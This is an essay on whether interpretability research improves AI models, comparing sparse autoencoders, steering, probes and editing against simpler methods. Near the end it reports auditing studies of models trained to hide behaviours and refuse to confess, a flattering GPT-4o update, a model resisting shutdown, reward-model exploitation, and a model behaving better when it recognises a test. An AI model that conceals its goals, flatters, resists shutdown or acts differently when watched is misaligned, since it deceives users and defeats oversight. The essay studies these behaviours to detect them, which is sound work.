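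Researchers can test an interpretability analysis by using it to predict how a model will handle interesting new inputs. Someone who knew that some of CLIP's neurons respond to both written words and pictures, for instance, could have predicted that it would mistake an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod. Researchers can also use the analysis to guide edits that control the model's behaviour. The most demanding test is to replace a network that does something nontrivial with a simpler, reverse-engineered program.

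The word "nontrivial" rules out some of the field's best results. Nanda, Chan and colleagues replaced most of the neurons in their addition network with formulas, but adding two numbers modulo 113 doesn't require a network. Casper argued that people shouldn't use deep learning at all for a problem that a simple program can solve. He also thought that toy problems hide the hard part of the work, which is finding a good hypothesis about the mechanism. People can often guess the mechanism in a toy problem, but doing so in a real one may take more expert effort than anyone can supply.

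Casper insisted on judging every tool by one standard, partly because he considers interpretability tools interchangeable with other ways of debugging a model. He used a parable about two researchers trying to fix a racially biased classifier to argue that a method earns no extra credit for being difficult or interesting. He also listed useful things that researchers had already done without analysing circuits, and asked readers how excited they would be if circuit analysis had achieved the same things. Anyone who would be more excited is judging circuit analysis by a lower standard.

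*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* takes the argument further. It claims that there is probably a better way to do anything people want to do with interpretability, and that interpretability mostly explains phenomena already found by other means. For example, researchers saw grokking in a network's results before they looked inside the network for its cause. The post fairly asks for counterexamples, and at least one exists.

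### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that near-complete reverse-engineering of networks was no longer its main goal. Neel Nanda explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). The team wants its research to help people prepare for artificial general intelligence, which nobody can test yet because it doesn't exist. So the team picks a more specific intermediate goal, such as making future models not believe they are being tested. It then picks a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal.

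A proxy task is useful only if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to their real goal. The team admits that people can optimise too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss any lie the model plans more carefully. Researchers therefore have to keep checking how the task differs from their real goal, and change it when success on the task no longer shows progress towards that goal.

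The team also tries the simplest methods first, including some that don't touch a model's internals. These are prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probes and steering, and the team turns to complicated techniques when they fail. In one of its favourite examples, Anthropic used a simple steering vector during an audit to make a model less aware of being tested. In another, the team's own study of a model that resisted shutdown, reading the reasoning and changing the prompt were enough. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but they set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then look for an objective task that confirms they have found something.

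The team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and at first it judged them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations for a given number of active features. New designs improved this accuracy, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would allow anyone to do. Nanda says he didn't learn much in the first half of that year. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues later found another reason to distrust the measure when their tests on artificial data showed that an SAE could score well and still miss nearly all the true directions.

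The team learned more once it tested SAEs on practical tasks. It had expected classifiers built from interpretable features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget things. They did well when researchers needed hypotheses about behavior they couldn't explain. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, linear probes and steering vectors worked better. The team did not consider SAEs useless, but it cut back its work on them because it thought they were not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

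### Whether useful research can start from its uses

One critic of the programme doubts that anyone can plan a breakthrough by starting from its applications. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them, and they might have chosen duller problems if they had considered only work likely to produce applications within ten years. Potts similarly points out that people considered number theory useless until modern encryption, and neural networks a dead end until quite recently.

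These examples show that research that looks useless can become useful much later, so a lack of applications today is weak evidence that none will come. They give little help in deciding what to fund, because people forget curiosity-driven research that led nowhere, unlike the research that led to encryption. The DeepMind team grants that undirected research may produce the biggest discoveries and that part of the field should do it. Leo Gao's attempt at full understanding could be that part. But the team thinks too many researchers already prefer such work because they enjoy it. The two sides disagree about how much of the field should do undirected research, and neither has a good way to measure the right share.

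A different critic accepts that tasks are informative but worries about the effects of judging researchers by them. A method can improve a score without teaching anyone how the model works, and the reverse is also possible. Studying internals takes extra work, but researchers who do it compete with people who just write better prompts. If a research group keeps only the projects that win this competition, it will gradually lose the ones that produce understanding. The critic's example is a tool that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. Its developers acknowledge that it might describe structure that isn't there, so a good score would be weak evidence that its descriptions are accurate.

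The DeepMind team replies that a proxy task can test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to discover it. The team also counts predicting what an intervention will do as a task. These examples show that people can design tasks that reward understanding, but they don't settle the critic's prediction about which tasks a busy laboratory will choose.

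### Three improvements that began with analysis

Potts thinks the complaint that interpretability improves nothing is unfair, and he lists cases where he says it led to improvements. Such cases need checking, because engineers can find an improvement by trial and error and explain it later.

In the oldest example, from 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to project a network's activations back onto the image to show which patterns each part responded to. They applied it to the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. The filters in its first layer covered very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between, and the second layer contained distortions that they traced to the first layer's filters moving across the image four pixels at a time. They reduced the filters from 11 pixels wide to 7 and moved them two pixels at a time. The share of images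 for which the right label was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from about 18% to 16.5%.

In this case the analysis came first, and the designers used it to decide what to change. A team that tried several filter sizes without looking inside the model might have arrived at the same design, and Casper would want to know which approach took less work.

Potts also credits the discovery of induction heads with helping researchers improve state-space models. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it, so a model given "Zeiler and Fergus" once will predict "Fergus" after the next "Zeiler and". State-space models process a text by updating a summary of fixed size, without looking back at each earlier word. The designers of one such model, H3, tested older state-space models on small artificial tasks, including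 one based on induction heads. The older models had trouble recalling earlier words and comparing words across a text, so the designers built a layer that could do both. Potts says that BASED, a later architecture, also benefited from the discovery.

Interpretability's share of the credit is harder to judge for H3. The designers used the analysis of induction heads before they built H3, but they mainly took from it a behavioural test of whether a model can repeat what followed a token the last time it appeared. Researchers had used recall tests like this before anyone described induction heads. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* similarly argues that people discovered the sudden appearance of this ability in transformers by measuring the loss and asking models to copy random sequences, and that studying the heads added only that they appear at the same time.

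The register token is the best of Potts's cases. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes activations for each. In 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues noticed that a few patches, usually in plain areas of background, had far larger activations than the rest. Probes trained on those patches were bad at recovering a patch's position or pixels, but good at recovering what the whole image showed. The researchers inferred that the network was using uninformative patches as scratch space for information about the whole image, so they added spare tokens, called registers, for this purpose. The outsized activations disappeared from the patches, and the network's features became more useful for tasks such as locating objects.

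Counting right and wrong answers would not have revealed this problem. The researchers saw it inside the network, formed a hypothesis about its cause, and derived from it a remedy that worked. This is a counterexample to the claim that interpretability only explains what people have already found by other means, although one success in vision models does not show that such successes are common.

### Simple methods against sparse autoencoders

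The field put far more effort into SAEs than into any of those three projects, so the practical record of SAEs matters. The most thorough comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that Potts helped write. It tests whether a method can detect a concept in a text and whether it can make a model write about the concept.

The concepts came from the labels of SAE features for two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model and had another language model write texts with and without each concept. Methods that needed training got 144 examples per concept. For detection, the score is the probability that the method ranks a text that contains the concept above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

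To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards the concept. A judge model awarded 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things: how well the answer included the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (i), and how fluent it was (f). The overall score was their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with c = 1, i = 2 and f = 2 scores 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the score is zero, so a model that writes well about the Golden Gate Bridge when asked for a recipe scores zero.

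| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edit to activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (trained addition to weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

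Difference in means, the subtraction of averages that Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues used to find a sentiment direction, beat SAEs at both detection and steering. A classifier that counted words and didn't use the model at all also beat them at detection. The probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but steered worse than the SAE, so a direction can be very good for detecting a concept without giving much control over it.

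The comparison put SAEs at somewhat of a disadvantage. People must know a concept in advance to collect training examples for it, while training an SAE doesn't require specifying any concepts. The automatic labels were also poor. Many described single words when the feature may have responded to something more abstract, and Wu and colleagues think this explains at least part of the bad result. When they used the training examples to choose a better feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve.

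Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up on the point about labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users attach tags such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a given tag but not on other posts. They kept the 50 best matches that passed their other filters and used them to steer Gemma-2-9B. On several forums, the steering score came close to the one Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but prompting still did better.

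This shows that bad labels had hidden some of what SAEs can do. It doesn't show that SAEs match LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the earlier benchmark and did not test LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. Selecting the best 50 matches is reasonable for someone who wants a few working controls, but it is weak evidence about a typical feature. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, and expect researchers to find it more useful than companies will.

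In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), including Nanda, tested detection more carefully. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on a model's activations, and other classifiers on a few SAE features. They wanted to know whether SAEs would help a practitioner who already had the ordinary methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on one set of examples and scored it on another, first choosing from only the ordinary classifiers and then adding the SAE classifiers to the options.

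With plenty of clean data, the SAE classifier was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it as an option slightly lowered the average score. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this. They thought SAEs would help when data was bad, because a feature that already stands for a concept should need fewer examples. They tried training sets as small as two examples, very unequal numbers of yes and no cases, and wrong labels on up to half of the examples. On average, SAEs did not help in any of these conditions. SAE classifiers also often did worse than ordinary ones when the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance when the text was in another language.

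In one of those failures, interpretable features still made the classifier easier to repair. The task was to decide whether a sentence mentioned a living room. The classifier used eight features, including one labeled as being about living rooms and another about materials for scientific experiments. Another language model ranked the features by relevance from their labels alone, and a classifier that kept only the top one did slightly better on unfamiliar text, by 0.024 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. It is harder to read and repair a classifier trained on raw activations, but that classifier had performed better before the repair.

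Kantamneni and colleagues mention a few published successes for SAEs. In one, ablating SAE features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code when labelled data was scarce. In another, researchers used circuits of SAE features to find and remove a bias from a classifier. Each success concerns a single example, and the comparisons with other methods varied in rigour. This limited evidence, together with the two benchmarks, supports the DeepMind team's judgement that SAEs are a poor choice for someone who already knows which concept to look for.

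### Finding a fact and changing it

Casper's second test, control by guided edits, assumes that an engineer who knows where a network stores something also knows where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights.

Causal tracing is a method for locating facts in a model. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model may assign a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle". If the experimenter adds random noise to the words "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original activations one layer, or a few neighbouring layers, at a time and records how much of the lost probability returns. Layers that restore much of the probability presumably carry the fact.

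Other researchers had used causal tracing to design ROME, a method that changes a fact by rewriting weights in a single layer. On average, tracing pointed to the early and middle layers, where ROME works very well. But when Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts separately, many seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME usually edits. If location mattered, edits to each fact should have worked best at the layers where tracing had found it.

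The tracing results did not predict where edits would succeed. At layer 6, the usual choice, their correlation with edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer, because edits at every other layer tested succeeded almost completely. This strengthens the practical conclusion, because an editor who ignored the tracing and chose nearly any layer would have done well.

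Hase and colleagues then changed the editing problem to try to restore the link between causal tracing and editing success. In the version most like causal tracing, the editor has to make the model give the right answer despite the noise. Tracing somewhat predicted success in this version, but always choosing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose one.

Causal tracing may correctly identify where a fact passes through the network and still be useless for choosing where to edit. To override "Seattle", an edit only has to insert "Paris" where later layers will use it, and there may be many such places. The study therefore undermines the habit of treating a successful edit as proof of an explanation more than it undermines tracing as an explanation. Interpretability research led to ROME, and ROME works, but the finding that inspired it doesn't explain why it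 works.

### Using internals while a model trains

Editing changes a finished model. Some newer methods use a model's activations during training, where an improvement can become part of the model itself.

LoReFT, one of the methods in *AxBench*, is a mild example. It trains a small edit to the activations without changing the weights. It scored 0.741 for steering, about a fifth higher than the 0.615 for LoRA, which trains an addition to the weights. Prompting scored higher than both. LoReFT depends on an idea from interpretability, that networks represent concepts along directions, but nobody has to understand the particular edit that training finds, so a sceptic could fairly call it ordinary machine learning applied to an unusual part of the network.

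Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does require interpretation. It addresses emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers look for directions in the model's activations that are active during this training and work out what each one represents. They choose the directions that represent concepts they don't want the model to use, and remove those components from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

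Fine-tuning with selected directions removed cut the rate of misaligned answers roughly tenfold compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without making the model worse at the task it was trained on. A person or another model had to interpret the directions to decide which to remove, so the result depended partly on interpretation. This result doesn't show that the method beats every simpler remedy. An engineer who can add better training examples may not need it, and it is most useful when nobody knows which examples to add or has a way to get them.

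### What citations and a survey can show

A list of successes and failures depends on who compiles it. Mosbach and colleagues tried to measure the influence of interpretability and analysis research on natural language processing. They began with every paper published from 2018 to 2023 at two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, and added the papers that these cited or that cited them, for a total of 185,384. Most of these papers had not been assigned to a conference track, so the researchers used a classifier to predict each paper's topic from its title and abstract. The classifier distinguished interpretability and analysis papers from others with 78% accuracy on one test set and 88% on another.

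Interpretability and analysis papers were well cited. A random one from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year, and only the ethics and large language model tracks did better. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the track, though this was also true of other tracks. Interpretability papers often connected parts of the literature that would otherwise have been further apart, and only the large language model track ranked higher on this measure.

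Of the survey's 138 respondents, 61% did not work on interpretability. All but five considered the work important. Most thought that progress between 2019 and 2024 would have been slower without it but still possible. Among those outside the field, 60% said it had given them research ideas. Respondents valued it most for work on bias and reasoning and least for engineering large language models, where 31% called it unimportant. Those who knew the field better tended to rate its effect on progress lower. They may be better informed, or they may have read more of the field's mediocre papers, while outsiders see only the famous ones.

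Finally, Mosbach and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of 556 papers from the graph and another 29 that survey respondents had named as influences. The largest group was 456 papers from outside the field that drew heavily on one of its ten most cited works. More than a third of these proposed a new method, and Mosbach and colleagues call them concrete counterexamples to the claim that the field's work doesn't influence modelling improvements. But of the 50 most cited papers from outside the field, which include well-known models and datasets, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability or analysis paper. The researchers conclude that interpretability findings probably did not drive the most influential work.

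Citations are good evidence that other researchers use the field's results, but weaker evidence that the results made models better. Papers most often cite influential interpretability work as background. A program decided which citations counted as heavy influence. Even when a new method builds on a finding, it may not outperform methods that don't. The category of interpretability and analysis was also very broad. It included some heavily cited datasets that measure stereotypes in a model's output, so a paper that used one to reduce bias counts as influenced by the field even if nobody looked inside a model.

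Doctoral students made up 41.3% of the survey's respondents, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who did not do research. Few of them could have said what the companies that build the largest models use. Several respondents, including one who wrote "It's cool! That's enough for me," also objected to measuring the field by its usefulness.

### The flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users found that it had begun to flatter them and agree with almost anything they said. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The fault is close to an ideal test of interpretability as engineering, because it was real, unexpected and present in a widely used product.

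As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part in detecting or fixing the model's flattery. Potts says people noticed it in the model's behaviour, looked for its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. He calls the broader complaint, that interpretability isn't helping with safety, the hardest-hitting on his list. He remains optimistic about the long run but says he has no success story to point to.

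This one episode shows that a company could diagnose and repair a serious fault quickly without interpretability. It doesn't show that interpretability would have failed, since OpenAI may not have tried it, or may have tried it without saying so. Potts concludes from this that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would spend heavily on teams of people and AIs that try to make it misbehave, and rely on them in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for the day when those tests begin to fail, which he thinks will certainly come.

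### How much of the dispute is about a word

Potts says the "merely analysis" objection defines the field too narrowly, because the best interpretability techniques tend to be ones that people can use directly to improve models. He thinks a narrow definition might affect the field's reputation and funding, but it doesn't threaten the research.

This is correct but incomplete. Classifying the use of spare tokens in a vision transformer as interpretability or as engineering does not change how well the network finds objects. The DeepMind team agrees that much of its current work is not mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense, and it also considers the classification unimportant.

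However, a defender can also define the field too broadly. Potts answers the complaint that interpretability hasn't improved anything by arguing that all major innovations come from extensive study of how networks learn and behave. He counts that study as interpretability even when it was informal and relied on intuition. He uses the same broad definition against Sutton's Bitter Lesson about scaling. Early transformers tracked word order with a scheme that worked badly on long texts. Researchers studied its limitations and found better schemes, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. Potts says scaling up the old scheme would not have been enough.

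That is a good argument for studying models, but by that standard almost any improvement that somebody thought about first would count as a success for interpretability. Potts also applies the broad sense inconsistently. He says informal analysis found the causes of GPT-4o's flattery, so by his own standard the repair would be a success for interpretability. He counts it as a failure because he is asking there what the field's specialised techniques contributed.

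Potts's reply to people who think analysis is overrated depends less on definitions. He compares them to structural engineers who say they don't need models of wind shear, and argues that deep causal theories always eventually lead to new techniques. His comparison assumes that interpretability will produce such theories. Wind engineers can already calculate the load on a bridge, but no theory of neural networks yet lets anyone build a better network nearly as reliably.

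Whatever we call interpretability research, we can test whether someone who studies a model's internals builds a better model than someone with the same time and money who doesn't. Registers are good evidence that this can happen, and concept ablation is promising. For steering and detecting known concepts, the careful comparisons of 2025 mostly favoured simpler methods, and the gap was smaller but remained in the 2026 comparison. Those comparisons used small open models. Almost nobody has run the equivalent experiment on commercial models, or on problems that no one could name beforehand, where SAEs have looked most useful.

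## How interpretability differs from evaluation and ordinary machine-learning practice

The benchmarks that compared SAEs with prompts and word counts treated them all as ways of doing the same task. Most researchers would say that interpretability also has a separate purpose, which is to explain why a model does what evaluation shows it doing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, compares this to the shift in psychology from behaviourism, which studied only what people visibly did, to cognitive neuroscience, which also studied the brain.

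### Two networks with the same perfect score

A well-known example of the difference comes from modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. They compared two networks that both learned to do this perfectly, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight.

Both networks placed the numbers around circles. The one with ordinary attention seemed to add the angles, like the network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues had explained. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Clock. The other seemed to find the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and work out which slice of the circle contained that midpoint, a method they call the Pizza.

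The Pizza method is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock face. On a clock, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and so do 12 and 4. Both pairs have their midpoint between the centre and 2. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4, but their midpoint is on the opposite side, towards 8. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, so a network can get the answer by identifying the line. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. For example, 5 and 11 add up to 4, while 1 and 7 add up to 8.

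The two methods also give different scores to each possible answer c. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, then on a single circle

Clock: score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The right answer always scores 1 under the Clock, but under the Pizza its score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a clock face, where w is 30°, the right answer's Pizza score is 0.87 when the numbers are 1 and 3, 0.5 when they are 12 and 4, and 0 when they are 5 and 11. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but some pairs come close. A Pizza network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

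Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles in each network. With one circle left, the supposed Pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for pairs a certain distance apart. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the supposed Clock network still got every sum right. Both intact networks would have scored 100% on an evaluation that counted correct answers, so nobody could have used that evaluation to predict that removing the same number of circles would affect them differently.

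However, the two networks may have more in common than this suggests. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined the original networks and trained hundreds of new ones. They grouped each network's neurons by frequency and studied each group as a whole. If a network added angles before its neurons received them, the inputs to a group should lie on a circle. In both original networks, the inputs filled a disc, as they would if the network added the two positions together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but that networks don't learn it in practice. If so, part of Nanda's account would also need revising. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* likewise finds a single abstract algorithm in both networks, despite differences in the details.

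The networks still responded differently to losing circles, so whether they use one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers. No accuracy test could settle the dispute, because all the networks add correctly. The distinction between what a model does and why it does it therefore still holds, even if its most famous example turns out to be misdescribed.

### Behaviour as evidence about mechanisms

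Zhong and colleagues examined the networks' internals, but one of their measures can be calculated without seeing the weights. It uses only the score that a network gives to the right answer for each pair of numbers. The measure is close to 0 if that score depends mostly on how far apart the numbers are, as expected for the Pizza algorithm, and closer to 1 if it doesn't. The supposed Pizza network got 0.17 and the supposed Clock network got 0.85.

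Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think the field overlooks behavioural evidence. They agree that a network's success at a task doesn't reveal how it does the task, but they call the split between mechanistic and behavioural approaches "at best, misleading". Researchers study behaviour to find out what needs explaining, and they judge most interventions by what the model does afterwards. The pattern of a model's mistakes also helps them choose between hypotheses. Someone who noticed that a network was unsure about 5 and 11, and about 1 and 7, might guess that it used the Pizza method before they examined its internals.

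A benchmark total hides such patterns, so Williams and colleagues recommend studies that focus on edge cases and how models break down. Their argument undermines any attempt to separate evaluation from interpretability by the kind of evidence each uses, but the two still differ in the questions they are used to answer.

### Right answers for bad reasons

Lee and colleagues want interpretability to become a form of evaluation. Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. The English sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender, but the Spanish one has to, and the model chooses the masculine. The translation is valid, but a grader who sees only this sentence can't tell whether the model chose the masculine because the person is a doctor, which would be a symptom of bias.

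Suppose researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose masculine forms and is active whenever the text mentions a doctor. If all the doctors in their examples are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron may be responding to the profession or to the gender. Only a response to the profession would be evidence of bias. To find out which it is, the researchers need examples that separate the two, such as a male nurse or a doctor the text identifies as a woman.

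Lee and colleagues therefore set three conditions for using an interpretation to evaluate a model. It must be falsifiable, so that engineers can rely on it to repair a known fault. It must be reproducible across runs and on unfamiliar inputs, so that it can reveal bad reasoning behind good answers. And it must be predictive, so that researchers can anticipate failures nobody has tested for. They rate four families of methods as follows.

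| Methods | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model must first predict concepts that experts have chosen and then base its answer on them. In one study, a model that graded knee arthritis from X-rays improved considerably when experts corrected the concepts it predicted. But an expert's list of concepts is hard to reuse for another task. The features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find are hard to reproduce because they depend on the text used to find them. In one case, a feature for refusing requests that was found in chat conversations didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

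The ratings are judgements from a position paper and aren't based on experiments. They are also hard to apply to whole families of methods, because the same method can support both testable and untestable claims. For example, a researcher can use a probe to support a claim that an intervention could refute, or one that nothing could refute. The table also omits circuit analysis, which produced some of the field's most testable claims.

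Even so, the translation example shows that the usual distinction is too simple. "This model chooses a person's gender by their profession" is an explanation. It becomes an evaluation when somebody applies a standard, such as a law against using gender stereotypes, and finds that the model violates it. People can evaluate a model's reasons as well as its answers, but they need interpretability to evaluate the reasons.

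### Casper's claim that the tools are interchangeable

Stephen Casper, who proposed the three engineering tests for interpretability, makes a more radical objection. He thinks interpretability tools are entirely interchangeable with other ways of describing, evaluating and debugging a model. An engineer might learn that a model gets 85% of cases right, that a slight change to an image fools it, that it still works after losing 90% of its weights, that its training data has a bias, or that a certain circuit produces a certain behaviour. Casper sees all of these as the same kind of finding, each worth knowing if it helps.

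His parable about a biased classifier is based on a 2015 incident in which Google's image software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice, a skilled interpretability researcher, finds the neurons that seem responsible and publishes five kinds of evidence for her account of them. When someone edits the model accordingly, it begins labelling gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks through the training images, notices how few show Black people, and suggests adding more. Retraining with the new images mostly fixes the problem.

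Casper invented Alice and Bob, so the story illustrates his view but isn't evidence for it. A reader pointed out that Google's remedy, still in place in 2018, was to stop the software from labelling anything as a gorilla, which required neither Alice's skills nor Bob's.

In Casper's parable, Alice and Bob both offer explanations for the model's mistake. Alice's is false, while Bob's, that the model had seen too few examples, is true. The lesson for researchers is that the quickest way to a true explanation may be through the training data instead of the weights, which isn't quite the lesson Casper wants to draw. The parable doesn't show that explaining a mistake is the same activity as counting mistakes, even if an engineer sometimes needs only one of them.

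Casper could reply that this is a disagreement about a word, and he does say that engineers need not care about the term "interpretability". When another reader asked him what alignment research would fall outside his broad notion of interpretability, he said not much would, except most work on giving AI systems the right goals.

But researchers can test a consequence of his claim. If tools that use a model's internals are interchangeable with other tools, adding them should provide little benefit to an investigator who already has good behavioural tools.

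### What internals add to an audit

Researchers test this with auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden behaviour and measure how much a tool helps an investigator discover it.

In an early and influential auditing game from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams who didn't know this had to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. Sparse autoencoders helped, but the successful teams also searched the training data, so the result, though often cited as a success for interpretability, doesn't show how much studying the model's internals contributed.

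*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools separately. Each model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. The study combined two ways of teaching each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

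With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tools didn't use the target model's internals. One used a second model to write many varied openings of texts for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. One of these two had the target write the user's side of the conversation, a technique from Marks's audit.

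Tools that used model internals helped only with some models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model, and steering the target towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

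Part of the best tools' advantage may come from better prompts. The agent could give hints to the model that wrote prompts for those tools, whereas the SAE tool and two others read activations from the same 50 generic prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could turn up accurate evidence without helping the agent, because the agent underused the tool, couldn't tell the evidence from noise, or didn't turn it into a hypothesis. A human expert might have done better with the same evidence.

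A tool can also seem to reveal something inside a model when a simple question would have revealed it too. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to rule this out. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of those pieces. For example, a model might say yes to a risky action when oversight was low and logging was off. A third of the models were also trained to give the true reason for each decision, a third were trained to give a false one, and the rest learned no explanations. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes along with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict its other decisions.

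The benchmark rests on a mathematical limit. Let D be the decisions the investigator has seen, V the model's own explanation and W the tool's output, and let A be the best accuracy anyone could reach with them. Then

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information that W adds about the model's next decision for someone who already has D and V and knows the details of the case. If I is zero, the tool can't improve predictions of that decision, however much else it reveals about the network. If I is 0.02 in natural units, the tool can improve them by at most ten percentage points.

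When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, only gradient-based tools reliably helped. These tools measure how much the decision would shift if each piece of information changed slightly, and they added three to five percentage points. SAEs, circuit tracing and a method that reads a model's intermediate predictions provided no reliable benefit. Their outputs mostly reflected what information the model had been given rather than which parts of it determined the answer.

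The tools that helped were those most like behavioural experiments. An investigator free to ask more questions could learn much the same by changing one piece of information at a time. The benchmark put SAEs at a disadvantage in one respect, because it used a public set of SAEs made before anyone trained the hidden rules into the models. But the rules were simple and the investigator knew every piece of information that might matter, so a real audit would be harder in most ways.

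*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar pattern in audits of medical models with planted biases. Auditors without access to a model's internals found its bias more often when the model stated it more often. All three interpretability tools helped auditors find a bias about race, but steering made them worse at finding one about age.

These results support part of Casper's claim. Investigators who can question a model well have so far gained little from examining its internals, and have sometimes done worse by using them. The gains have been clearest when the model refused or was unable to explain its behaviour, the case that worries safety researchers most. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that all such games use behaviours that researchers implanted through narrow training, and that nobody knows whether the results apply to behaviours that arise naturally.

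### When a model recognises the test

Examining a model's internals may be more useful when the evaluation itself is in doubt. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users, so a good score is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Anthropic faced this problem when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The auditors found a direction in the model's activations that represented awareness of being evaluated. When they subtracted it during the tests, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

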